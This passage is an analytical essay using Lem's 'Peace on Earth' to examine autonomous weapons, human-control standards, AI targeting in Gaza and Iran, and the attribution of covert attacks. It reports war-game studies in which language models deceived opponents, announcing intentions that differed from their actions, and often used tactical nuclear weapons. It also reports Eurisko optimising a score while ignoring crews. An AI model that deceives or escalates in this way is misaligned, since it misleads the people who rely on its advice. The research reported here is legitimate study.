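Ukraine uses around 400 types of drone, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Most of these types have nothing to do with each other, but they share airspace and radio frequencies, and somebody has to know which drones are friendly. Ukraine manages this with Delta, software that began in 2016 as a digital map drawn by volunteers for soldiers in the Donbas. Delta now combines data from drones, satellites, microphones and civilians who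 report sightings to a chatbot. Ukrainian commanders already see much of their own army through a computer, and Bondar and Mande think the drone force would be ungovernable without a program of this kind.

No general has ever understood a whole army, though. A commander in 1944 probably couldn't repair a radio, but he could ask someone who could repair it and explain what had gone wrong. In Lem's second stage, machines have designed the parts too, so for the first time there would be nobody to ask.

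### How far machines design weapons

A designer who can test enough versions of a complicated system doesn't have to understand it, as a computer program had already shown when Lem was writing. In 1981 the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat entered a war-game tournament in which each player spent an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. His program, Eurisko, fought thousands of simulated battles and kept the changes that helped. It arrived at a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armed, and won. The organizers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a fleet that destroyed its own damaged ships so they wouldn't slow the others. Lenat had sorted through the program's ideas between runs, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first victory.

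Eurisko needed a score to optimize, which Lenat and the organizers supplied. The imaginary crews of the damaged ships didn't count towards the score, so sparing them would not have improved it. A program that designed real weapons this way would have the same fault if people left something they cared about out of its score.

Machines have also generated designs for real weapons. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, reported that they had changed a drug-design program to seek poisonous molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours, it generated 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic. The researchers didn't make any of them. A chemist would still have had to find a way to produce each molecule and check that the prediction was right.

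By 2026, software was the part of weapons design that machines did most. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) links to a September news report in which the AI company Anthropic described Russian developers using AI to build software for attack drones. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon introduced its own rules for AI-assisted programming on 8 September. By the end of 2024, the Ukrainian system OCHI had collected two million hours of combat drone video, which developers can use to train target-recognition programs.

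People still decide what to build, find the parts, run the factories and choose which new version goes to the front. Lem's second stage requires machines to design, test and produce weapons in a continuous loop, and no army is known to have such a loop. Software is the easiest thing to develop this way because copying it doesn't take a factory.

### Computers in government

Lem makes a parallel argument about politics, in five steps:

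1. Politicians can't keep up with everything that happens in their own countries, so they rely on advisers.
2. Advisers to different parties contradict one another, so politicians bring in computers to help.
3. The computers select and process the material that politicians reason from, and this largely settles what they decide.
4. The parties conclude that human advisers are unnecessary middlemen and drop them.
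5. When two computers disagree, the government appears to decide, but it follows a third computer.

Lem's historians call the result "computerocracy". The leaders believe they reach their own conclusions, but they only ratify the computer's. In the second half of the century, a winning party sometimes makes its computer a minister without portfolio. Programmers become the most important people in the state and take a loyalty oath, which is not very effective.

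The problem in the third step is older than computers. Henry Kissinger complained in his memoirs that officials would offer a president several options of which only one was realistic. A president who distrusted the list could ask somebody else, and rival advisers had reasons to point out what was missing. So in Lem's argument, most of the damage comes from the fourth step, when the parties dismiss the people who might have noticed a bad selection. Competing computers could reveal some bad selections, as long as politicians compared their answers themselves instead of asking a third machine to do it.

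Parts of the satire have already come true. In August 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he often used chatbots for a second opinion, and critics objected that nobody had voted for ChatGPT. The next month Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed a program called Diella as minister for public procurement to end corruption in government contracts. Rama is formally responsible for Diella's work. In December a court put the head of the agency that built Diella under house arrest as part of an investigation into rigged tenders. Lem's doubts about the programmers' oath look reasonable, although neither case shows a machine making a government's decisions.

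### Understanding, choice and the power to stop

Lem doesn't distinguish between three losses that can occur separately: the loss of control, of understanding, and of real choice. An officer who lays a minefield understands how a mine works and chooses to use it, but he can't stop it from exploding when a child steps on it. A patient may not understand an operation but can still refuse it. A minister who receives one realistic proposal may understand it perfectly and be free to reject it, but has little real choice if nobody has prepared an alternative.

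In the mock review, the generals no longer understand the army, and the politicians have lost real choice without noticing. Lem writes least about people's power to stop the machines. His governments could presumably switch their computers off, but a party that did so would have to compete with others that hadn't, and the risk of falling behind may keep anyone from doing it.

The usual terms for human control mostly concern this last power. Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, popularized three of them in *Losing Humanity* (2012). With a human in the loop, a weapon attacks only when a person gives the command. With a human on the loop, it can attack by itself, but a person watches and can override it, as a ship's crew can after switching on a Phalanx gun. With a human out of the loop, it selects and attacks targets without further human involvement.

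A few attacks have reportedly taken place with no person in the loop. Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes a test near Bakhmut in Ukraine, about two years before his article, in which ten drones with AI target recognition killed at least two soldiers. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the chosen area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." According to the same article, autonomous drones also killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything itself, from planning its route to choosing how to strike, but elsewhere in their paper they say that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Part of the trouble is that, as Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

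"Meaningful human control" is a more demanding standard. Article 36, a British organization, introduced the phrase in 2013 and later listed what it requires. The technology must be predictable, the user must have accurate information about it and where it will be used, someone must be able to intervene in time, and someone must be accountable. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave a more exact account in 2018. They required that a system respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and that its actions be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for it.

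### The official rules

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive on autonomy in weapons. It requires designers to build weapons that let the people in charge apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and Lawfare, a website on law and security, says many people wrongly believe it bans certain kinds of weapons. It does require thorough testing. According to a letter from Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) to Defense Secretary Hegseth, it also requires that weapons work as intended, operate within a limited area, resist enemy manipulation and allow people to terminate their use.

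Gallego wrote because he feared that the Pentagon would weaken these safeguards in a hurry. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump had ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and to take corrective action. It also orders agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on. This removes manufacturers' possible power to shut down such a system and leaves that power with the chain of command.

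Members of the Senate want a law as well. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Armed Services Committee approved a draft requiring that people be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" and forbidding the military to let AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. However, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill doesn't specify what human judgment would involve in practice.

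Other governments have chosen different words. British policy since 2022 has required "context-appropriate human involvement". In 2018 China listed five features of the weapons it considered unacceptable, one of which was that nobody could stop them once they had started. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), an appeal by the Stop Killer Robots coalition to governments at the UN talks on autonomous weapons, calls for meaningful human control and a complete ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

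One of Lem's last generals provides a test case for these definitions. Lem writes that people kept the highest commands for a while but doesn't say what powers they had. Suppose the general sees every planned attack on a screen and has one button to veto it and another to stop the whole army. He doesn't know why the army chose these targets.

| Standard | Does the general meet it? |
|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Yes, if he approves each attack |
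| Human on the loop | Yes, if he has time to press the button |
| US directive, 2023 | Unclear, since "appropriate" has no fixed meaning |
| NSPM-11, controllability | Partly, because he can stop the army but can't judge what he sees |
| Senate draft, 2026 | Yes, on paper, because he is responsible |
| China, 2018 | Yes, because he can stop the army |
| Meaningful human control | No, because he lacks the information and understanding |

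He wouldn't stay in the loop for long. If a million synsects each proposed one attack and he approved one every second, he would need eleven and a half days without sleep. He could easily pass most of the tests, but he would fail the last one even with unlimited time.

The American directive also doesn't cover systems that aren't weapons, so it might not apply to a computer that recommended targets to Lem's government. Bondar and Mande propose to close this gap by applying the usual definition of an autonomous weapon to targeting software too, whatever drone or missile carries out the attack. This seems right, since the important decision is made in the software. But a program that only recommends targets would still fall outside their definition as long as a person pressed the button to launch the attack.

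### What a veto is worth

Suppose a program recommends 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. The general can't tell which, so he vetoes 300 at random. On average he removes 270 correct targets and 30 wrong ones. Of the remaining 700, 70 are wrong, which is still 10%. His veto reduces the number of attacks but doesn't make them more accurate.

Another officer knows enough to catch half of the wrong targets and mistakenly rejects only 5% of the correct ones. She approves 50 wrong targets and 855 correct ones, so her error rate is 5.5%. More generally, let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of wrong ones that an officer stops, and r the share of correct ones that he stops. The error rate among approved attacks is

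e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − r)]

If c equals r, the result is e, so a veto improves accuracy only if the person using it can tell wrong recommendations from correct ones better than chance.

People often accept a computer's answer without checking it properly, a tendency called automation bias. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and some then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answers. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course for officers could therefore make the problem worse. However, the participants were members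 of the public, and trained soldiers might behave differently.

A second study from 2024, by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, gave 558 people a harder choice. They saw a quick series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to recall how one was marked and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot commented on each answer, but its disagreements were random. When it disagreed, people usually changed their minds. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, so they would have done better to ignore it. These participants weren't soldiers either, and they had little evidence besides a fading memory. But an officer who has to judge a blurred video in a few seconds may not have much more evidence than they did.

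### Target lists in Gaza and Iran

The best-known reports of AI targeting support concern Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on an Israeli system called Lavender, drawing on interviews with six intelligence officers. The system rated people by how likely they were to be militants and marked as many as 37,000 as suspects. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The army had reportedly checked a sample of the system's identifications and found that about 10% were wrong. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants, described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said that analysts examined every target independently.

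If the officers' figures are right, one person could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks, and about 3,700 of the names would have been mistakes. Checking that a target is a man would catch only the mistakes where the target is a woman. The Israeli officers' position resembles that of Lem's general, except that they could have understood much more if their commanders had given them time.

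The American military used AI in its 2026 operations against Iran, which began on 28 February. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded them, said in March that people always made the final decision, while AI could reduce hours or days of work to seconds. Maven Smart System, the main targeting software, became a permanent Pentagon programme the same month. On the first day of the operations, a strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed more than a hundred people, most of them children, according to Iranian officials. According to American press accounts of a preliminary inquiry, the cause was outdated target data, as the building had once been part of a neighbouring military base. If so, people may have made the original mistake, which leaves the question of whether anyone had time to catch it.

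Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The evidence from both wars is still poor because it comes mostly from anonymous officers and from officials with an interest in the matter, and nobody outside the armed forces can compare the error rates of strikes planned with and without AI.

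### Language models in nuclear crises

War games offer cleaner evidence about machines as advisers, although the wars are imaginary. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, the models assessed the situation, announced their intentions and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Over 21 games, they often deceived each other and reasoned about what their opponents believed. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare, but no model ever surrendered or conceded everything to its opponent. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games and escalated much more in games with a known final turn.

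Payne's games had no human players for comparison. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared 214 national security experts with several older models in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts made broadly similar decisions but differed on individual actions, and the models' simulated discussions contained little real disagreement. This matters for Lem's second step because politicians who consult computers to escape quarrelling advisers may miss a disagreement that would have exposed a mistake.

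*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tests whether the language of a question affects a model's advice. Nine models play Alpha, the only country with nuclear weapons, in a contest with Beta over a resource called oranium. Each round, they choose a level of pressure from 0 (pass) to 10 (nuclear launch). The earlier moves are the same in every version, so any difference in the last round comes from the language. The models are less likely to launch when asked in Japanese.

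Launching is the best move under the rules of that game, because it eliminates the opponent and ends the game, so a model's choice to launch doesn't show that it would recommend a real strike. The researchers presented the task as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about using nuclear weapons. The effect of language is still worrying, because a government could get different advice about the same crisis depending on whether an official translated the question first, and the official might never find out.

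### When the machine is right

There is also a good case for giving machines more influence. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* would have done better to trust their ship's computer. They shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board, after some of them, under stress and expecting an attack, reported that it was descending towards them. The computer had correctly recorded it as climbing.

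The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers. A robot doesn't need to shoot first to protect itself, and it doesn't take revenge for a dead friend. Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines in Iraq agreed that they should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect. The White House memorandum similarly claims, in more general terms, that AI can enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians.

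A more accurate targeting system can lead to more mistakes if it makes an army attack more often. An army that hits 100 targets with a 10% error rate makes ten mistakes. If a new program halves the error rate but finds 500 targets to hit, the army makes 25. The number of targets can grow by much more than that. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that it had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza and that an AI system had produced 100 a day in the 2021 war. At that pace, the error rate would have to fall to about a seven-hundredth of its old value to keep the number of wrong targets the same.

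Arkin's own design avoids this problem because the machine can block attacks but can't propose them. His "ethical governor" is a program that checks proposed attacks against a set of rules. If people choose the wrong target 10% of the time and the program blocks half of those attacks but no correct ones, the error rate among the remaining attacks falls to about 5.3%. The program would still need to recognize a school or a surrendering soldier, which is hard for the same reasons as finding targets.

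Testing could partly answer whether military AI makes fewer mistakes than people. But Pentagon projects don't always follow the department's own guidelines for AI, according to a congressional watchdog's report described by Eisner (2026) in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The Senate bill would require the Pentagon to share details of its safety tests and report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress.

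## Attacks that look like accidents

In the mock review, even the best computer can't determine whether a country is at war. Lem describes rain so corrosive that it destroys roads, power lines and factory roofs, and nobody can find out whether pollution or sabotage caused it. Cattle fall ill, a hurricane wrecks the coast, a drought ruins the harvest, and an enemy might be behind any of them. Some synsects focus sunlight to heat the air and bring rain, others absorb heat to make fog, and a swarm of agents as small as viruses may be steering the hurricane. Every government officially denies doing any of this.

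Investigators can't question a captured synsect as they once could a captured spy. *Peace on Earth* also treats infant mortality and cancer rates as suspicious. More scientists work for intelligence services, and their results become less clear. Military academies teach "cryptocryptics", which Lem defines in the novel as the "secret study of the secret use of secret weapons indistinguishable from natural phenomena".

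In Lem's scenario, some governments stage "natural" disasters in their own countries to turn their people against another country, making them so obviously artificial that everyone blames the enemy. Nazi Germany created a similar pretext on 31 August 1939, when German agents posing as Polish saboteurs seized a German radio station at Gleiwitz, near the border. The next morning Hitler invaded Poland, where Lem, then 17, was living in Lwów.

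### War is peace, without Big Brother

In George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), "War is peace" is a slogan of the ruling Party. Three superstates fight an endless war that none of them can win. The war uses up goods and keeps people obedient, and the Ministry of Truth rewrites old newspapers whenever the enemy changes. One character, Julia, suspects that the government itself fires the rocket bombs that fall on London.

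Lem mentions Orwell to disagree with him. In the mock review, peace turns into war because technology has erased the line between natural and artificial things, and no totalitarian conspiracy is needed. Orwell's citizens are ignorant because the Party hides the facts, so an honest newspaper or an open archive would help them. In Lem's future, heads of state would be as confused as their citizens even if every newspaper were honest. The contrast isn't complete, since a government that stages its own disasters needs propaganda too.

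### What a formula can do with a sick cow

Lem's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An enemy can cause harms that match natural ones.
2. No test can tell the two apart.
3. Therefore nobody can know whether there is a war.

For hurricanes, the first premise is still false. A mature hurricane releases heat at well over 100 times the rate at which the world generates electricity, and nobody knows how to steer one. Between 1962 and 1983, the US government tried to weaken hurricanes by dropping silver iodide into their clouds. On one day in 1969, Hurricane Debbie's winds fell by 31% after aircraft seeded it. But researchers later saw unseeded hurricanes go through the same changes, so they couldn't tell whether seeding had ever worked. This lends some support to Lem's second premise, because even the people who intervened couldn't separate their effect from the weather.

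A natural outbreak of disease is easier to imitate. In 1984, 751 people in and around The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, fell ill with salmonella. State health officials considered sabotage but blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers. A year later, after a quarrel among the leaders of a nearby religious commune, police learned that its members had put the bacteria in salad bars to keep voters away from a local election.

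Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a suspicion. Let p be the probability of an attack before the evidence comes in, and let L be how many times likelier the evidence is if there was an attack than if there wasn't. The new probability is

pL / (pL + 1 − p)

Suppose a government gives a cattle epidemic a 5% chance of being an attack. If sick cows look the same either way, then L = 1 and the probability stays at 5%, however many cows the vets examine. If they find a virus strain that is four times as likely in an attack as in a natural outbreak, the probability rises to 0.2/1.15, or about 17%. Three independent findings of that strength give L = 64 and raise the probability to 77%.

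Lem's second premise means that L is always 1. That could be true of a single epidemic, but it is hard for an attacker to maintain over a long series, because doing damage requires causing more epidemics than would occur naturally. Suppose a country normally has four a year and the enemy adds another four. Eight or more would happen by chance in about 5% of years, so one bad year proves little. But the chance of forty or more in five years, when twenty is normal, is about 1 in 19,000. The attacker can avoid such an unlikely total by attacking rarely, but that also limits the damage. However, a high count shows only that something has changed. New farming methods or a warmer climate could have the same effect, and in Lem's future the calamities strike every country at once.

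Staged attacks make it harder to tell who is responsible. Suppose the government's critics initially think there is a 90% chance that a corrosive rain is natural, a 5% chance that the enemy caused it and a 5% chance that their own government did. Chemists then prove that the rain is artificial. This rules out a natural cause, but the finding is equally likely under the other two explanations. The critics now know that the country was attacked, but they think the enemy and their own government are equally likely to have done it, at 50% each.

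### Yellow rain

When Lem wrote the mock review, newspapers were covering a real dispute about suspicious rain. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) traces the dispute to September 1981, when the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, gave a speech in West Berlin accusing Soviet-backed forces of toxin warfare in Laos and Cambodia. He followed it with a detailed report to Congress in March 1982. The alleged targets were Hmong resistance fighters, the Khmer Rouge and their villages.

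Refugees had described aircraft spraying yellow material and people falling ill afterwards, and some brought out leaves with yellow spots. Chester Mirocha, a plant pathologist at the University of Minnesota, found mycotoxins, poisons made by fungi, in several samples. He wrote in 1982 that chemical or biological warfare had killed 75,000 to 100,000 people in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan.

The spots were also full of pollen. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, came to think they were bee droppings. In The Harvard Crimson's *Bumblebees or the Soviet Union?* (1983), he lists the resemblances: the same diameter, colour, texture and number of drops per square foot, and affected areas the size a mass flight of bees would cover. Spots from one alleged attack in Laos averaged 3.2 millimetres across, and the droppings of an Asian honey bee averaged 3.3. Distillations, a history-of-science magazine,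 explains that the pollen grains were hollow because bees digest the inside and excrete the shell. Meselson's team also found about as much mycotoxin on other plants in South-East Asia as on the spotted leaves.

To explain the pollen, American officials suggested that the Soviets had mixed it in to help carry the poison into people's airways. That explanation assumes someone had collected tons of pollen that bees had already digested. Hollow pollen is almost certain if the spots are droppings and very unlikely if they are a weapon, so L is far below 1.

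In 1984 Meselson went to Thailand with Thomas Seeley, a bee expert from Yale. *Scientists call "yellow rain" claim a lot of old bee faeces*, a newspaper story from that year, reports that a five-minute shower of droppings fell on them in a forest, hitting Meselson on the forehead and leaving about 200 spots per square metre.

Seeley, Nowicke and colleagues pointed out that nobody had produced a medically authenticated victim, a canister or a munition. Critics pointed to a gap in their case in 1985, asking whether anyone had tested ordinary bee droppings for the toxins. Most specialists now accept that the spots were bee droppings, although the US government has never formally withdrawn its accusation. The Hmong refugees had fled a war, and explaining the spots doesn't account for everything that happened to them.

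The same kind of detective work later exposed a real weapon. In April 1979 at least 66 people died of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Meselson at first found this plausible. He and his colleagues were only able to investigate in the 1990s, when they mapped where the victims had been on a single day and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. Sheep and cattle had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away. Lem's investigators ask whether a livestock disease is natural or artificial, and Meselson's team used a map and a weather record to answer that question for Sverdlovsk, thirteen years or more after the deaths. The cause was an accident at a weapons plant, a third possibility that neither government had publicly proposed for yellow rain.

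### Havana syndrome

The argument over "Havana syndrome" has moved in the other direction, as the official view grew more sceptical and then lost its standing. It began in late 2016, when American diplomats in Cuba reported vertigo, severe headaches and other symptoms like those of a head injury. Officials in other countries later reported similar problems. Many victims suspect a Russian directed-energy weapon.

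Some of the diplomats had recorded a piercing noise. In 2019 two biologists, Alexander Stubbs and Fernando Montealegre-Zapata, matched one of the recordings to the call of a Caribbean cricket. In Cuba, as in Laos, people seem to have mistaken insects for a weapon, the reverse of the mistake Lem's soldiers could make. The cricket explains only the recording, though, not why people were ill.

Lillis's *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about 'Havana Syndrome'* describes how the official judgements changed. An intelligence panel concluded in 2022 that pulsed electromagnetic energy could "plausibly" explain some cases of Havana Syndrome. In 2023 the intelligence agencies said they could not link any case to a foreign adversary, and in January 2025 they called foreign involvement very unlikely. Associated Press' *US intelligence finds no proof* (2025) adds that two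 agencies still thought it possible. The government had secretly paid more than $10 million for a device that emits pulsed radio waves and contains Russian components. The device may show that such a weapon could exist, but it isn't evidence that anyone used one.

In June 2026 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, withdrew the 2023 and 2025 assessments. Her office said they had left out relevant intelligence and relied on "absence of evidence". The House Intelligence Committee's *Chairman Crawford Statement on Director Gabbard's Recall* (2026) calls them fraudulent. Neither objection provides new evidence of an attack.

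Failing to find evidence of an attack can be good evidence that there wasn't one, depending on how likely investigators were to find it. Suppose they start out thinking an attack is 50% likely. If they had a 90% chance of finding proof of a real attack and find none, the probability falls to 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. If they had a 10% chance, it falls only to 47%. Sceptics and victims seem to disagree mainly about how high this chance was. Sceptics think that years of searching should have turned something up, while victims think that the agencies didn't search properly or that the weapon leaves few traces. Doctors examined some patients long after their symptoms began, which supports the victims' view. Officials have also said that other causes explain the vast majority of cases, so "Havana syndrome" may be several unrelated things.

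DefenseScoop's *Pentagon disburses Havana Syndrome compensation, rebrands team focused on 'Directed Energy Bio-Effects'* (2026) reports that in July the Pentagon renamed its team on "Anomalous Health Incidents". The new name presupposes that directed energy caused the illnesses, but the Department of War announcement offers no evidence for this. The announcement also mentions the first compensation payments, which total nearly $3 million. Compensation makes sense whatever the cause, because the victims are ill.

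The matter is still open. According to Marschner's *Un mal mystérieux frappe de nouveaux responsables américains* (2026), at least six new suspected cases had reportedly been under treatment since the summer at Walter Reed, a military hospital near Washington. In WJCT News' *'The Havana Syndrome' authors detail mysterious attacks on U.S. diplomats and spies* (2026), two television journalists who had followed the story for ten years argue that a foreign power attacked the diplomats and that parts of the US government covered it up.

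### Lights over Copenhagen

On 22 September 2025, Copenhagen Airport closed for four hours after people saw what officials described as two or three large drones nearby. TimesLIVE's *Drones that shut Copenhagen Airport flown by 'capable operator', Danish police say* (2025) reports that the closure affected about 20,000 passengers. The objects came from several directions and switched their lights on and off. More sightings followed at other airports and at Denmark's main fighter base. The prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, called it the most serious hybrid attack (a hostile act short of open war) yet on Danish infrastructure. She didn't name a culprit, and Russia denied involvement.

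Nine months later the police closed the case. Jeppesen and Rasmussen (2026), in *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown*, report that investigators had no suspects and could neither confirm nor rule out that drones had been present. B.T.'s *Medie* (2026) reports that eight of the country's twelve police districts had reached a conclusion, and none of the eight could establish that illegal drones had flown. But the Danish armed forces concluded from soldiers' observations and technical data that drones had flown over military sites several times that month.

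The Danish justice minister said that adversaries in hybrid warfare don't reveal themselves, so some questions may never be answered. One would expect the same lack of answers whether an adversary had stayed hidden or never existed, so a government that treats a lack of evidence as typical of the enemy can never discover that it was wrong.

Belgium also had a wave of drone sightings that autumn, including some near Kleine-Brogel, an air base believed to hold American nuclear weapons. Rostampour's *Drone Incursions in Belgium Spark Probes, NATO-EU Response* (2025) reports that the defence minister, Theo Francken, compared them to a spying operation. Within weeks, the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* reported that many of the alarms were false. sUAS News' *Pano Investigation* (2026) reports that a Belgian television programme found no confirmed hostile drones, despite €50 million of emergency spending.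 Federal prosecutors still had 29 files open on about 40 incidents. In Italy, prosecutors traced dozens of drone alerts at an EU research centre with nuclear facilities to a phone-signal booster in a nearby home, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russian drones spotted near EU nuclear facility were just false alarm* (2025).

At least some of the drone activity was real. *Russia waged a drone campaign in Europe* (Burrows, 2026) describes a report that found Russia had probably launched drones from "shadow ships" to watch military sites and test NATO's air defences. In September 2026, Lithuania said that a Russian drone shot down by NATO jets had been carrying explosives (Nerozzi, 2026, *Russian hybrid attacks ramp up across Europe*). Experts can look for evidence of a drone's origin by taking the wreck apart and reading the part numbers.

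| Case | Suspicion | Best evidence for an attack | State of the case in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow rain | Soviet-backed toxin warfare | refugees' accounts, toxins in some samples | bee droppings widely accepted |
| Havana syndrome | Russian energy weapon | symptoms, a device that could work | official assessments withdrawn, no agreed cause |
| Drones over Copenhagen | Russian hybrid attack | eyewitnesses | closed without proof of drones |
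| Drone over Lithuania | Russian drone | wreckage with explosives | the object identified as a drone |

The sightings also show why the calculation with three independent findings is too optimistic. After the first airport closes, more people look up and report more aircraft, stars and hobby drones. A hundred reports prompted by the same news story are much weaker evidence than a hundred independent ones.

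### How investigators name a hacker

The main objection to Lem comes from research on cyberattacks. Computer programs, like synsects, cannot be questioned about who sent them. Attackers can also route them through other countries, and many people used to think that tracing them was nearly impossible. Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan disputed this in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), arguing that attribution is a matter of degree. Investigators compare the code with earlier attacks, study the attackers' habits and mistakes, consider who would benefit, and draw on intelligence from spies. No single clue has to be conclusive, and attribution usually improves with time and effort.

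Stuxnet closely resembled the kind of attack Lem had in mind. In 2009 and 2010, this program damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz by changing their speed, while showing the operators recordings of normal readings so that the damage looked like ordinary equipment failure. The disguise worked until a security company in Belarus discovered the program in June 2010, which gave researchers a copy to study. Within months they had worked out its target from the code. Most experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted it.

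False clues can also fail, because they have to fit everything else investigators know, including things the forger may not know. In February 2018 a cyberattack disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Part of the malware appeared to link it to North Korean hackers, but researchers at the security company Kaspersky noticed that this part didn't match the rest and was forged. In October 2020 the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks.

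The third step of Lem's argument doesn't follow from the first two, because even if no test can tell artificial rain from natural rain, people can learn about an attack from an intercepted order, a defector or a quarrel in a commune. His best reply is that unhumanization removes these sources. If machines choose and carry out the attack on their own, there is no order to intercept, and no officer defects out of guilt. But somebody who hopes to gain from the attack still has to build or release the machines. An attacker who wants concessions also has to let the victim know who is responsible, which a perfect disguise prevents. Attacks meant only to weaken a rival don't have this drawback, and Lem mostly describes those.

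### Acting before anyone knows

Governments often have to act before investigators can establish what happened. The Copenhagen investigation took nine months, but the airport had to decide within minutes whether planes could land. Within a week, Denmark announced a temporary ban on all civilian drone flights before a meeting of European leaders (Silk, 2025, *Denmark bans civil drones after more sightings*). In November 2026, the Polish military authorized shooting down a Russian drone, then held fire when it turned east, according to Vivdych (2026), *Kh-101s, a helicopter, and drones*.

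A government can act sensibly without knowing the truth. If a needless response costs C and failing to respond to a real attack costs M, responding is worthwhile when the probability of an attack is above

C / (C + M)

If a collision would be 100 times as bad as closing an airport, the airport should close at any suspicion above about 1%. If retaliating against an innocent country would be nine times as bad as letting a guilty one go unpunished, the government should be more than 90% sure before it retaliates. At 17%, it should close the airport but not retaliate, because uncertainty is a much stronger reason against drastic responses than against cautious ones.

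An enemy can take advantage of this caution. A few lights in the sky may be enough to stop a hundred flights, and an enemy who is wrongly blamed for a signal booster gets the same result without doing anything. One closure costs little, but a country that took precautions against every storm, sick cow and strange light would soon be spending a great deal on them. Ljunggren (2026), in *Russia Launching Near-Daily Attacks Across Europe*, writes that the Kremlin's attacks are becoming part of everyday life there. Lem was right that the line between war and peace could blur in this way, although European governments are less helpless than the ones he imagined. They can identify some attackers quickly and others after a few years, and the danger lies mostly in what they do before they know who was responsible.

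### A treaty against weather weapons

Governments had already restricted the military use of weather modification before Lem included it among his imagined weapons. From 1967 to 1972, American aircraft seeded clouds over Laos and Vietnam to lengthen the rainy season and turn the North Vietnamese army's supply routes to mud. The Pentagon kept the operation secret until the press exposed it, and people in the seeded areas had no reason to think they were having anything other than a wet year. In 1974, officials told the Senate that they could only estimate how much rain the operation had added.

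The Environmental Modification Convention of 1977 bans hostile changes to the environment that have "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects" on another member state. The understandings negotiated with it define "widespread" as several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" as months, or about a season. The ban covers artificial earthquakes, tidal waves and hurricanes. Nobody has turned any of these into a usable weapon, though the US Army accidentally set off earthquakes near Denver in the 1960s by pumping liquid waste deep underground. Both superpowers joined, perhaps because they were giving up very little. A country that suspects a violation can ask for a committee of experts and complain to the UN Security Council, but no member has ever done so. The experts would have to show that somebody had caused the disaster, and any permanent member of the Council could veto action on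 their findings.

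## Why arms agreements come too late

Lem doubted that the superpowers could ever agree to ban a weapon they wanted. He makes two arguments for this in the mock review, without distinguishing them.

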